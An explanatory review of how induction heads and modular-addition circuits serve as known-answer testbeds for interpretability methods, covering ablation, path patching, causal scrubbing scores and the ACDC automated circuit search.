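# Induction heads and modular addition networks as testbeds for interpretability methods

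## The two circuits and what it takes to test a method on a known answer

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal activations, as well as its behaviour, to work out how it computes its outputs. They have reverse-engineered two mechanisms in small networks unusually thoroughly. One is the induction head, a component of language models that continues repeated text. After "A B ... A", it raises the probability that "B" comes next. The other is the procedure by which a small network adds two whole numbers modulo p, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p.

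Both circuits have since become test cases. A researcher with a new technique for finding mechanisms inside networks can run it on either one, compare the output with the published account, and judge roughly how far to trust the technique on a model that nobody understands. The comparison is only as reliable as the published account, so it matters exactly what each account claims and how it was derived.

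### Inside a transformer

Both mechanisms occur in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position in the text. The residual stream is a running total to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the total into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The model assigns the highest probability to the token with the highest logit.

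Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position so far, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much the head reads from each position. When most of the weight falls on one position, researchers say that the head "attends" to it. The head then adds up the values, which carry the information it moves, in proportion to the weights.

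Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Each layer multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result (these entries are the layer's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream.

A circuit is a subset of these components and the connections between them that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, with components or learned features as nodes and flows of information as edges.

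### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues showed how their induction heads behave on the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, which repeats the name Dursley. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "Dursley" into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". The text so far is "Mr. Dursley ... Mrs. Durs", and the next token should be "ley". Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) describe the minimal mechanism step by step in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. On this text, it works as follows.

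1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of the first "ley" attends one place back, to the first "Durs". It adds to the residual stream at "ley" a vector that encodes "the preceding token is Durs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, the second "Durs". Its key at the first "ley" comes from the vector that the previous-token head wrote there. Query and key match, so the head attends from the second "Durs" back to the first "ley".
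3. The head's value at that position encodes the token "ley" itself. The head adds this to the stream at the second "Durs", and the logit of "ley" goes up.

In step 2, the key at each position describes the token before it, so a search for "Durs" finds the token that came after "Durs". If tᵢ is the token at the current position i, and tⱼ₋₁ is the token just before an earlier position j, then the attention score from i to j contains a term tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁, where the matrix W makes the term large when the two tokens are the same.

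A single layer of ordinary attention cannot do this. A first-layer attention score depends on the vectors at positions i and j, and neither yet contains information about the token at j−1. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information to the vector at j. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains this requirement and reports that one-layer models never formed induction heads.

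The procedure does not depend on which tokens are involved, so Elhage and colleagues tested it by giving a two-layer model without MLP layers a sequence of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which does not help on such a sequence, yet the heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also checked the weights. If the account is right, W should match tokens to themselves, and the matrix that maps an attended token to the logits should raise that same token's logit. Either property tends to produce positive eigenvalues, and for the induction heads the eigenvalues of both matrices were strongly positive. The researchers consider this good evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of some token that it supposedly copies.

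Weights are much harder to analyse in models with MLP layers, so in the follow-up paper Olsson and colleagues redefined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. (They also argued, on separate evidence, that such heads supply much of a language model's ability to learn from its context.) A head can meet this definition by any mechanism. "Induction head" has thus come to name both a behaviour and a mechanism, and a method that identifies the right heads has not necessarily recovered how they work.

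Induction can involve more than the minimal circuit. Elhage and colleagues noted that some two-layer models develop a head that attends further back than one token, presumably so that later heads can match on more than one preceding token. They also mention a second possible algorithm, which can work when the residual stream contains information about position. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later found that the minimal circuit leaves a good deal of the induction heads' effect unexplained.

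### Addition on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on this task with modulus p = 113. The input has the form "a b =", and the network outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. The network is tiny, with a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest.

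The choice of task came out of an earlier puzzle called grokking, in which test accuracy rises sharply long after training accuracy is near perfect. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that this often happened in two-layer transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks. In the p = 113 network, training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Gromov (2023) reviewed the early literature in *Grokking modular arithmetic* and found that this late jump was the only clear characteristic that different studies reproduced.

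According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles. Full turns don't change the position on the circle, so the result is automatically modulo p. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, and the computation runs in three stages.

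First, the embedding matrix maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b to cos(wb) and sin(wb). Next, the attention and MLP layers multiply these together and combine the products, which gives the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Last, the output matrices compare the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer c:

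cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can hold, so this stage needs only a matrix multiplication. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network does this at several frequencies at once and adds the results, so the logit of c is approximately a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) over the frequencies k.

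A small case makes it concrete. Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5. One step on the circle is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn and 51.4 degrees more. That is the angle of 1, and 3 + 5 = 8 does leave remainder 1. The scores of the seven candidates are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
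|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(8−c)/7) | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With seven points on the circle, the correct answer leads the runner-up by 0.38. With 113, the points are closer together, so the runner-up scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, and the lead shrinks to about 0.0015. Changing the frequency k does not help because 113 is prime, so the same scores are just assigned to different wrong answers. Very large weights could widen the gap, but a lead of 10 in the logits would need a weight of about 6,500 on that one cosine, and the training procedure penalised large weights.

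Using several frequencies together solves the problem, because different wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one at different frequencies. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the correct answer. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but only about −0.65 at frequency 52. (The paper prints −0.56 here, apparently by mistake.) Their network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16 in either direction, would score about 2.6.

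The frequencies and their number vary between training runs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues' networks use three to eight frequencies. The procedure is also called the Clock, partly to distinguish it from algorithms that networks learn for the same task under other training settings.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

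Explanations of these circuits in terms of cosines and keys are causal hypotheses, which researchers test by intervening on the network. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with something uninformative and see what changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another randomly chosen input (called resampling).

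The choice of replacement value affects the measured loss, a measure of error. To test whether they could ignore the direct route by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP layer, Nanda and colleagues ablated it. Loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ when they set the route to zero, and to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ when they set it to its average. Accuracy did not change either way, so they concluded that they could leave the route out of their account. When they zeroed the attention heads, loss rose to 24.3, far worse than the roughly 4.7 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Zero is the crudest of these replacements because a component may never output zero in normal operation. If it never does, part of the damage comes from giving later layers a value that did not occur in training.

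Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and transplants an activation from one run into the other. In the Dursley example, one could replace the previous-token head's output at the first "ley" with its output from a text where "Pots" precedes "ley". If the minimal account is right, the induction head's key will no longer match the query, and the logit of "ley" will fall. Path patching narrows the intervention further by sending the transplanted value only along chosen routes, such as from the previous-token head into the induction head's key, and leaving every other use of that head's output unchanged. Researchers can use it to test whether the two heads connect through the key, which is a stronger claim than that both heads matter.

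Researchers use such interventions to grade a whole circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it has been replaced. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the average change in output when every path outside the proposed circuit carries values from another input, then divide it by the average change when the entire input is swapped. One minus this ratio, as a percentage, is the proportion explained. At 100% the circuit matches the model on every example, at 0% it does no better than the claim that no path matters, and a sufficiently bad hypothesis can score below zero.

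The same paper warns that such scores can mislead. If the output is the loss and the model is usually confident and correct, swapping the whole input raises the loss enormously. This makes the score's denominator so large that even a poor hypothesis scores near 100%. Averaging the loss over examples before comparing can also mislead, because a circuit that does better than the model on some inputs and worse on others can look like a perfect match.

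Faithfulness is also somewhat loosely defined. Nanda and colleagues removed nearly every Fourier component of the logits except those at the five key frequencies, and loss fell by 70%, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. They reasonably read this as confirmation, since it suggests that the removed components were noise. But a circuit that outperforms the network has not strictly reproduced its outputs. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a common standard by which a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen dataset. Recovering performance and matching outputs usually go together, but a method tuned for one can score lower on the other.

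### Built in, proved or inferred

"Known answer" can mean three rather different things, and the differences decide what a test on it is worth.

An answer is built in when someone chose the weights to make the network work in a particular way. Gromov did this for modular addition by writing down a formula for every weight in a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs. The weights are cosines, each with a frequency and a phase (a shift along the wave). The first layer adds a wave in a to a wave in b, and squaring the sum produces, among other terms, a wave in a + b. Gromov draws the phases at random, except that each neuron's two input phases must add up to its output phase. The waves that depend on a + b − c therefore reinforce each other when c is the correct answer, while the unwanted terms keep random phases and largely cancel out. The cancellation improves as the network gets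 wider, which makes the network more accurate.

We know exactly how a network with handwritten weights works, but training did not produce it. Gromov's construction uses every frequency, while the transformer trained by Nanda and colleagues used only five. Gromov presents evidence that ordinary training of the same architecture finds nearly the same weights, with phases that approximately satisfy his condition, but this match is an empirical finding and is not exact. A method might therefore recover the handwritten mechanism and still fail on a trained network, which has leftover structure and irregularities.

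Proving an answer means deriving, from a trained network's weights, a statement that must be true of the network, either by mathematical argument or by exhaustive calculation. This is practical for modular addition because, with p = 113, a computer can run the network on all 12,769 inputs in moments. Doing so proves what the network outputs, but not how it computes those outputs. Two networks that give the same answer for every pair may compute it differently, so a proof about mechanism has to involve the weights.

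Researchers infer most published circuits by examining weights and activations, running ablations, and writing down the explanation that fits best. "Ground truth" properly refers to mechanisms that are built in or proved. An inferred explanation may be incomplete or wrong, so "reference circuit" is a safer name when it serves as a standard of comparison.

Both circuits began as inferences, and their history shows that these inferences are good but fallible. Elhage and colleagues had to correct their diagram of how strongly the heads in the two layers interact, because a bug in their own linear algebra software had distorted it. In the modular addition network, Nanda and colleagues found that a simple formula at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 MLP neurons. The formula fitted the other 79 less well.

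In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) make the more systematic complaint that the field's standards of validity are ad hoc. They propose a set of axioms that an interpretation should satisfy, and they distinguish checking each step of an explanation by itself from checking the steps in sequence. The distinction matters because errors can compound. If an explanation has ten steps and each is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could in the worst case be wrong on half of them. They point out that all of Nanda and colleagues' evidence comes from checking steps individually. Palumbo and colleagues ran the sequential tests themselves and report that the account of modular addition satisfies the axioms, so their objection was only to how much the original evidence had established.

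Suppose a new method, run on a two-layer language model, returns a circuit with an extra attention head that the minimal account of induction does not mention. The method may have made a mistake, or it may have found one of the complications that the minimal account leaves out. Deciding between these requires other evidence, such as a direct intervention on the disputed head or a test on a network whose mechanism is built in. Agreement with the reference circuit is not conclusive either, because both may rest on the same wrong assumption, for instance that whole attention heads are the right units of analysis.

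Researchers studying modular multiplication mistook an effect of their analysis for a property of the network. Gromov reported that his architecture could learn to multiply modulo p, but he could not find a formula for the weights. Later researchers applied the Fourier transform that works so well for addition to multiplication networks and saw a dense spectrum that included all the frequencies. This suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the density to the transform. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so 3 × 5 is 3⁶, which equals 1, the remainder when 15 is divided by 7. When the analysis uses waves in the exponent rather than in the number itself, the embedding becomes sparse, the neurons fall into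 groups by frequency, and the network turns out to reduce multiplication to addition. If anyone had adopted the dense-spectrum account as a reference circuit in the meantime, a method that recovered the real algorithm would have failed the test.

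## Hypotheses tested by hand: causal scrubbing and path patching on induction heads

The minimal account of induction was an incomplete reference circuit. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, devised causal scrubbing, a way to score explanations of neural networks, and tested it on the induction heads of a small language model. The minimal account recovered only 35% of what the heads contribute, and most of the evidence suggested that the account was at fault rather than the method. In 2023 some of the same researchers tested the account again with a simpler method called path patching, apparently on the same model, and the account scored 28%. In both studies the researchers wrote each hypothesis by hand, tested it, looked at where it failed and wrote a better one.

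### How causal scrubbing works

An explanation of a network implies that certain changes inside it should make no difference. If a head uses only the current token, for example, its output on one text should be interchangeable with its output on any other text that has the same current token. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation by making every swap the explanation permits, all at once and at random, and checking whether the network still performs as well.

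To test an explanation with causal scrubbing, researchers first have to write it down precisely. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph (the interpretation), and a mapping that pairs each node of the interpretation with a part of the model. Any unpaired part of the model is treated as irrelevant.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and must report whether either of the first two exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C does nothing useful. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be equivalent to its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3, so the researchers may replace the first with the second when they run the network on (5, 6, 7). They may not take B's activation from (8, 0, 4), because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not.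 C's activation can come from any input.

The full procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a random reference input from the dataset.
2. Look at every part of the model that feeds the output. If the hypothesis pairs a part with a feature, pick a random new input on which that feature has the same value.
3. If the hypothesis gives a part no role, take its activation from a random input. All such parts that feed the same node share one random input.
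4. Treat each new input from step 2 as the reference for its own part, and repeat steps 2 and 3 one level further back until every path reaches the input.
5. Run the network forward on this patchwork of activations, record the loss, and average over many repetitions.

The sharing in step 3 keeps the result the same whether an attention layer is drawn as one node or as eight. Resampling also suits the claim under test better than replacing outputs with zeros or averages. Researchers who call a component irrelevant usually mean that its output contains no information useful for the task, not that the network would run normally without it. Resampling keeps the component's usual range of outputs and removes only their connection to the current input.

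### How path patching works

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a path patching hypothesis as a list of the paths from input to output that matter, without specifying which features travel along them. This makes path patching a special case of causal scrubbing. It also takes less compute, because each test needs only two inputs: a reference input for the important paths and a counterfactual input for all the others.

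The difficulty is that paths share components. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

Suppose the hypothesis is that f₁ makes no use of what f₀ computes. Changing the output of f₀ would also change what reaches the final output directly, and the hypothesis does not cover that route. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore copy every shared piece of the graph until each path has its own copy of the input, an operation they call Treeify. Written out in full, the network becomes

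G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

With the same input in all four places, this computes the same output as the original network. To test the hypothesis, the researcher puts the counterfactual input at x₃ and leaves the other three unchanged. If f₀ doubles its input, f₁ multiplies its input by ten, the reference input is 1 and the counterfactual is 5, the original output is 33. Changing only x₃ gives 113, so the hypothesis is false. Replacing the output of f₀ everywhere would give 121, and the extra 8 comes from f₀'s direct route to the output.

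All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input. Suppose three components compute the same quantity and a later layer averages them. If each component received a different counterfactual input, the average could be a value that the network never produces in normal operation, which a shared input prevents.

Two averages give the proportion explained by a hypothesis H. With δ for the difference between two outputs, x_r for a reference input and x_c for a counterfactual one, they are:

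AUE = average of δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))

ATE = average of δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))

proportion explained = 1 − AUE/ATE

Here G_H is the patched network, AUE is the average unexplained effect, and ATE is the average total effect. For induction heads, the researchers replaced the full ATE with a narrower baseline, the effect of swapping only the paths that run through the induction heads. A score of 0% then means the hypothesis does no better than the claim that those heads are irrelevant.

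*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) has since proposed a common theoretical foundation for work of this kind. It treats an explanation as an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network's low-level detail.

### Causal scrubbing on a two-layer model

Redwood's model has two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. The team identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads from their attention patterns. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Other researchers later reused the model to test automated circuit search.

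The researchers measured loss only after selected tokens. To choose them, they predicted what would follow each token from what generally follows it, then predicted again using what had followed it earlier in the same text as well. They selected the token if the extra information improved the predictions by some margin. They didn't select tokens by whether induction would give the right answer in a particular passage, because they also wanted to explain how the model decides when to use induction.

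On these tokens the full model had a loss of 0.160. When the induction heads ran on another random text while everything else ran on the real one, the loss rose to 0.213. The induction heads therefore reduce the loss by 0.053, and a hypothesis's score is the percentage of this reduction that remains after the swaps.

The minimal account implies that an induction head's values and queries should come straight from the token embeddings, with no contribution from layer 0, and that its keys should come only from what the previous-token head copies from one position back. Testing each claim separately restored 90% of the difference for values, 51% for queries and 79% for keys. Testing all three together restored 35%.

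The joint score is close to 36%, the product of the three single scores, and the two match to within about two percentage points in every later round. This is what one would expect if each error independently weakened the heads' contribution. Testing the claims one at a time would have made the account look much better.

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
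|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| The same tokens, also through other layer-0 heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| As above, with certain layer-0 heads left untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As above, but with a specific claim about some of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The improvement to 62% came from allowing additional routes. Several layer-0 heads spend much of their attention on their own position, so their output there is a predictable transformation of the current token, which an induction head can learn to use alongside the plain embedding. Other heads may also attend partly to the previous token. The researchers allowed these routes but took the layer-0 attention patterns from another text, so the induction heads could not use the way those patterns depend on the real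 text.

Next they let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens, which allows longer matches. Their model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so at the second "urs" two tokens already match the earlier occurrence, and a head that uses both has stronger evidence for "ley". The score rose to 76%. Three tokens was the smallest window that captured nearly all the effect.

Part of the remaining shortfall came from heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one passage, for example, head 0.2 also attended to all the earlier ones. In layer 0 this has the same result as attending only to the current position, because every copy has the same embedding. But an attention pattern taken from another text points to the wrong positions, so the swaps destroyed information that the real model always has. When the researchers left these heads and the previous-token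 head untouched, the score reached 91%. They were happy with the score but not with the hypothesis, because it didn't explain how the untouched heads work.

To test a more specific hypothesis, they split the output of three such heads into two terms. The first is what the head would output if it attended only to its own position, and the second is the remainder. For the queries, they computed the first term from the real text and the remainder from the other text. They also returned the previous-token head to its restricted form. This hypothesis scored 86%.

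In an appendix, the researchers raise the score to 89% by accounting for positions where the previous-token head doesn't simply attend to the previous token. In "I've", for instance, it attends from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I". It also behaves unusually just after "a" or "an", and at full stops and the word "to". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and swapped attention patterns only within each group. They acknowledge that this division is too crude, since the head does different things at different atypical positions. Only this round relies on causal scrubbing's ability to swap activations between inputs that share a feature. The earlier rounds only cut or kept connections, which path patching can also do.

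### Path patching and the parroting head

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a model with the same design, in which the previous-token and induction heads have the same numbers. They scored their hypotheses on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts. Swapping the paths through the two induction heads produced an average absolute change of 0.702 in the loss per token.

The minimal account explained 28.2% of this. When the researchers added the routes through other layer-0 heads, the score rose to 48.6%. The extra routes substantially improved the scores for values and queries but raised the score for keys only from about 53% to 56%. Since this version had also cut off everything more than one token before the match, the researchers suspected that the keys depended on earlier tokens, possibly through head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens. With a three-token window for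 queries and keys, the score was 55.2%.

Every route that should matter for induction was now open, so the researchers looked at individual texts to see where the patched model still differed from the original. One passage mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". After the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk", as induction suggests. The patched model is worse at induction and so has a lower loss on "Jazz". Elsewhere in the passage, it has a higher loss on repeated words such as "Newport" and "Bat" (the start of "Batiste"), even where nothing in the immediate context suggests them.

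Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that head 1.5 performs both induction and what they call parroting, which treats a token's earlier appearance as evidence that it will appear again. The head can do this by attending to earlier tokens in proportion to how often such tokens tend to repeat, and copying them. Its attention patterns fit this, since it repeatedly attends to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC" whatever the current token is. Parroting requires the head's key to contain the token it might copy, a route the induction hypothesis had excluded. Adding that route for head 1.5 raised the score to 73.5%.

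They also compared the hypothesis without parroting on different kinds of token. The average unexplained effect was 0.219 on tokens where induction helps, against a baseline of 0.907, and 0.777 on less common tokens that had already occurred in the text, against a baseline of 1.444. The baseline for the full dataset is 0.432 here but 0.702 in the main series. The paper does not explain the change, so these results cannot be compared with the 55.2%. Within this comparison, the formula gives 76% explained on induction tokens, 46% on repeated tokens and 44% on the whole dataset. The hypothesis does much worse on repeated tokens than on induction tokens, as the parroting account predicts, but the percentage explained is no lower on repeated tokens than on the whole dataset. The attention patterns and the jump to 73.5% are therefore better evidence for the parroting account.

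### Why the two sets of scores differ

The 86% and 73.5% figures measure different things, so they can't be compared as estimates of how well researchers understand induction heads. Redwood's score compares average losses, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the full model has a loss of 1 on each of two tokens, and the patched model has 0.5 on one and 1.5 on the other. The average is still 1, so the hypothesis scores 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the absolute difference on each token before averaging, which gives an error of 0.5. The patched model's lower loss on "Jazz" therefore counts against the hypothesis on their measure, although it would count in its favour on Redwood's.

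The texts also differ. Redwood selected tokens where induction tends to be useful, and found that hypotheses recovered less when scored on all tokens. Behavior such as parroting matters more when all tokens are scored.

### What was wrong with the reference circuit

In both series, the minimal account nevertheless explains roughly a third or less of the induction heads' effect, and the same two changes (additional routes through layer 0 and a longer match) improve it.

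The low scores could in principle reflect a flaw in the methods rather than in the hypotheses. Higher scores after each refinement don't rule this out, because opening more paths usually raises the score, and the hypothesis that every path matters scores 100% by definition. But the researchers used attention patterns to choose which paths to open. They had seen layer-0 heads attend to their own position, to several recent tokens and to repeated tokens, and the corresponding changes were the ones that raised the score. Elhage and colleagues, who proposed the minimal account, had already described more complex versions. When Redwood asked some researchers who had worked on the later induction heads paper to guess the score, their guesses were roughly right. The results mainly correct other people, who had started to treat the simple circuit as the whole explanation.

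Most of Redwood's gains came from letting information about the same tokens arrive by more routes. Only the three-token window changed the procedure itself, and it accounted for 14 points. The minimal account therefore describes fairly well what the heads look for and copy, but it describes the wiring poorly. It omits several layer-0 heads that belong in this model's circuit, so a method that recovers the wiring will rightly produce a different circuit.

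Both studies examine one small model, and the researchers refined their hypotheses using the same behaviour they scored them on. Other models may use different extra routes, and the percentages may not apply to induction heads in general.

### What a high score leaves open

A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested data, but not that they are complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. With nine components, any five reproduce the result perfectly, so a hypothesis that leaves out the other four scores 100%. An average score can also hide large errors on rare inputs, and a high score on one set of texts does not guarantee a high score on another.

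False hypotheses can survive causal scrubbing too. If two features always occur together in the data, a researcher can mistake a detector of one for a detector of the other without lowering the score. A model may also contain components that suppress a heuristic where it doesn't apply. On data where the heuristic does apply, those components only worsen the model's performance, so a hypothesis that ignores them can look complete. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most, which would force its proponents to account for what they had left out.

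Scores also depend on how detailed a hypothesis is. Redwood used causal scrubbing to test three claims about how a small transformer checks whether parentheses balance. Two of the claims together recovered 88% of performance, but all three recovered only 72%, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and has more ways to fail. A vague hypothesis that scores 91% may therefore be worth less than a detailed one that scores 86%, as the researchers judged in the induction study. Neither causal scrubbing nor path patching has a formula for weighing detail against score.

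### How the result changed minds at Redwood

A few months after publication, one of the authors commented on the post that their biggest regret was having thought they knew what the scores meant. A score near 95% would have been reassuring, but they no longer knew whether an explanation scoring 50% was mostly right with some details missing or basically wrong. They proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

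Another comment shows that Buck Shlegeris came to see the negative results as the work's main contribution. He wrote that induction heads had turned out not to be the simple circuit many people claimed, and that the results helped persuade Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later, which he was glad of. He thought few others had adopted causal scrubbing partly because it is annoying to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, deservedly in his view.

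In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris recalls that the team applied causal scrubbing to various published explanations in late 2022 and found the numbers "pretty unimpressive". Other findings also discouraged the team. Ryan Greenblatt had spent months studying how small language models choose between "is" and "was", and had found a mass of small heuristics and corrections that he saw no easy way to write down. When the team considered possible uses of interpretability, they often found an easier route that did not require a human-readable explanation. Greenblatt's general lesson, which fits the induction studies well, is that an intervention can show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour without showing how much of the behaviour it accounts for.

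The induction result would not justify such a broad retreat by itself, since a few rounds of refinement raised the hypothesis's score from 35% to 86%. Other hypotheses can also do well under causal scrubbing. In reply to Shlegeris, another researcher reported that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well when tested with their own informal version of the method.

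## Automated circuit search on the two circuits

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues searched by hand for the paths that matter. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this search with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which they ran on Redwood's two-layer model. Researchers using ACDC still have to choose the behaviour, the data and how to divide the network into units, and afterwards work out what each remaining part does.

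### How ACDC works

ACDC treats the network as a graph whose nodes are MLP layers and attention heads, usually with separate nodes for a head's query, key and value. An edge connects two nodes when the output of one feeds into the other. The researcher supplies texts that show the behaviour, corrupted texts that do not, and a threshold τ.

The algorithm measures damage by the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned model. If the full model gives each possible next token t a probability P(t), and the pruned model gives it Q(t), the divergence is

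D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log (P(t) / Q(t))

This is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it is never negative. The search then runs as follows.

1. Start with the whole graph, at the output node.
2. Pick one edge into the current node, and replace what it carries with its value on a corrupted text (or, in some experiments, with zero).
3. Run the pruned model and average the divergence over the data. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
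4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move back towards the input, node by node.

The search tests each edge once, keeping all earlier deletions in place. Conmy and colleagues describe each test as a simple causal scrubbing hypothesis about which connections matter. A larger threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. The procedure does not identify the correct τ, so the researchers ran the search at many thresholds and compared the results.

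"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" recommends KL divergence over a task score, such as the lead of the correct answer over a wrong one. Some components reduce the task score, and a search that maximises the score will delete them. The resulting circuit can then score higher than the full model instead of matching it.

### The induction test had no reference circuit

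The paper did not score ACDC against a reference circuit for induction, though it lists induction in the same table as five tasks that had one (three language tasks and two small programs compiled into transformers). For those five, it counted how many edges of the reference circuit ACDC recovered and how many others it included. The results depended heavily on the settings. On a task about choosing a later year, the area under the ROC curve was 0.853 when ACDC used KL divergence as its metric and 0.461 when it used the task's own score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

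For induction, Conmy and colleagues measured only each circuit's divergence and number of edges. They point out that this approach does not require earlier work to be complete or correct. This was sensible because scoring ACDC against the minimal account of induction would have penalised it for finding the extra layer-0 routes.

The graph of the two-layer, sixteen-head model has 305 edges. This matches the sum of 24 edges into layer 0, 216 into layer 1, 17 into the output, and one inside a head for each of the 48 queries, keys and values. The data were 40 web texts of 300 tokens, all containing a pattern A, B ... A, B, where A and B are different tokens. The researchers measured the divergence only on the model's predictions of the second B.

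"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with adapted versions of two older methods. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to keep by gradient descent, with a penalty for each one kept. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to rank the components and keeps the highest-ranked. ACDC had a slight advantage. In the runs that set deleted edges to zero, every circuit with more than 20 edges that had the lowest divergence for its size came from ACDC.

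Two features of the comparison favoured ACDC. First, the rival methods keep or remove whole components, and the researchers counted every edge between the remaining components, so those methods could not remove a useless edge on its own. Second, the researchers chose the search order that worked better for ACDC on induction. ACDC normally visits higher-numbered heads first, but they reversed this within each layer, running from head 1.0 to 1.7 and then from 0.0 upwards. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so if relabelling the heads changes the circuit, the circuit partly reflects the search procedure. ACDC's small lead may be partly due to this choice of order.

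ACDC found the expected heads. The paper shows two example circuits at τ = 0.5623, one made with corrupted activations and one with zeros. Both contain the induction heads 1.5 and 1.6 and the previous-token head 0.0. This is encouraging, but it doesn't check the connections between the three heads.

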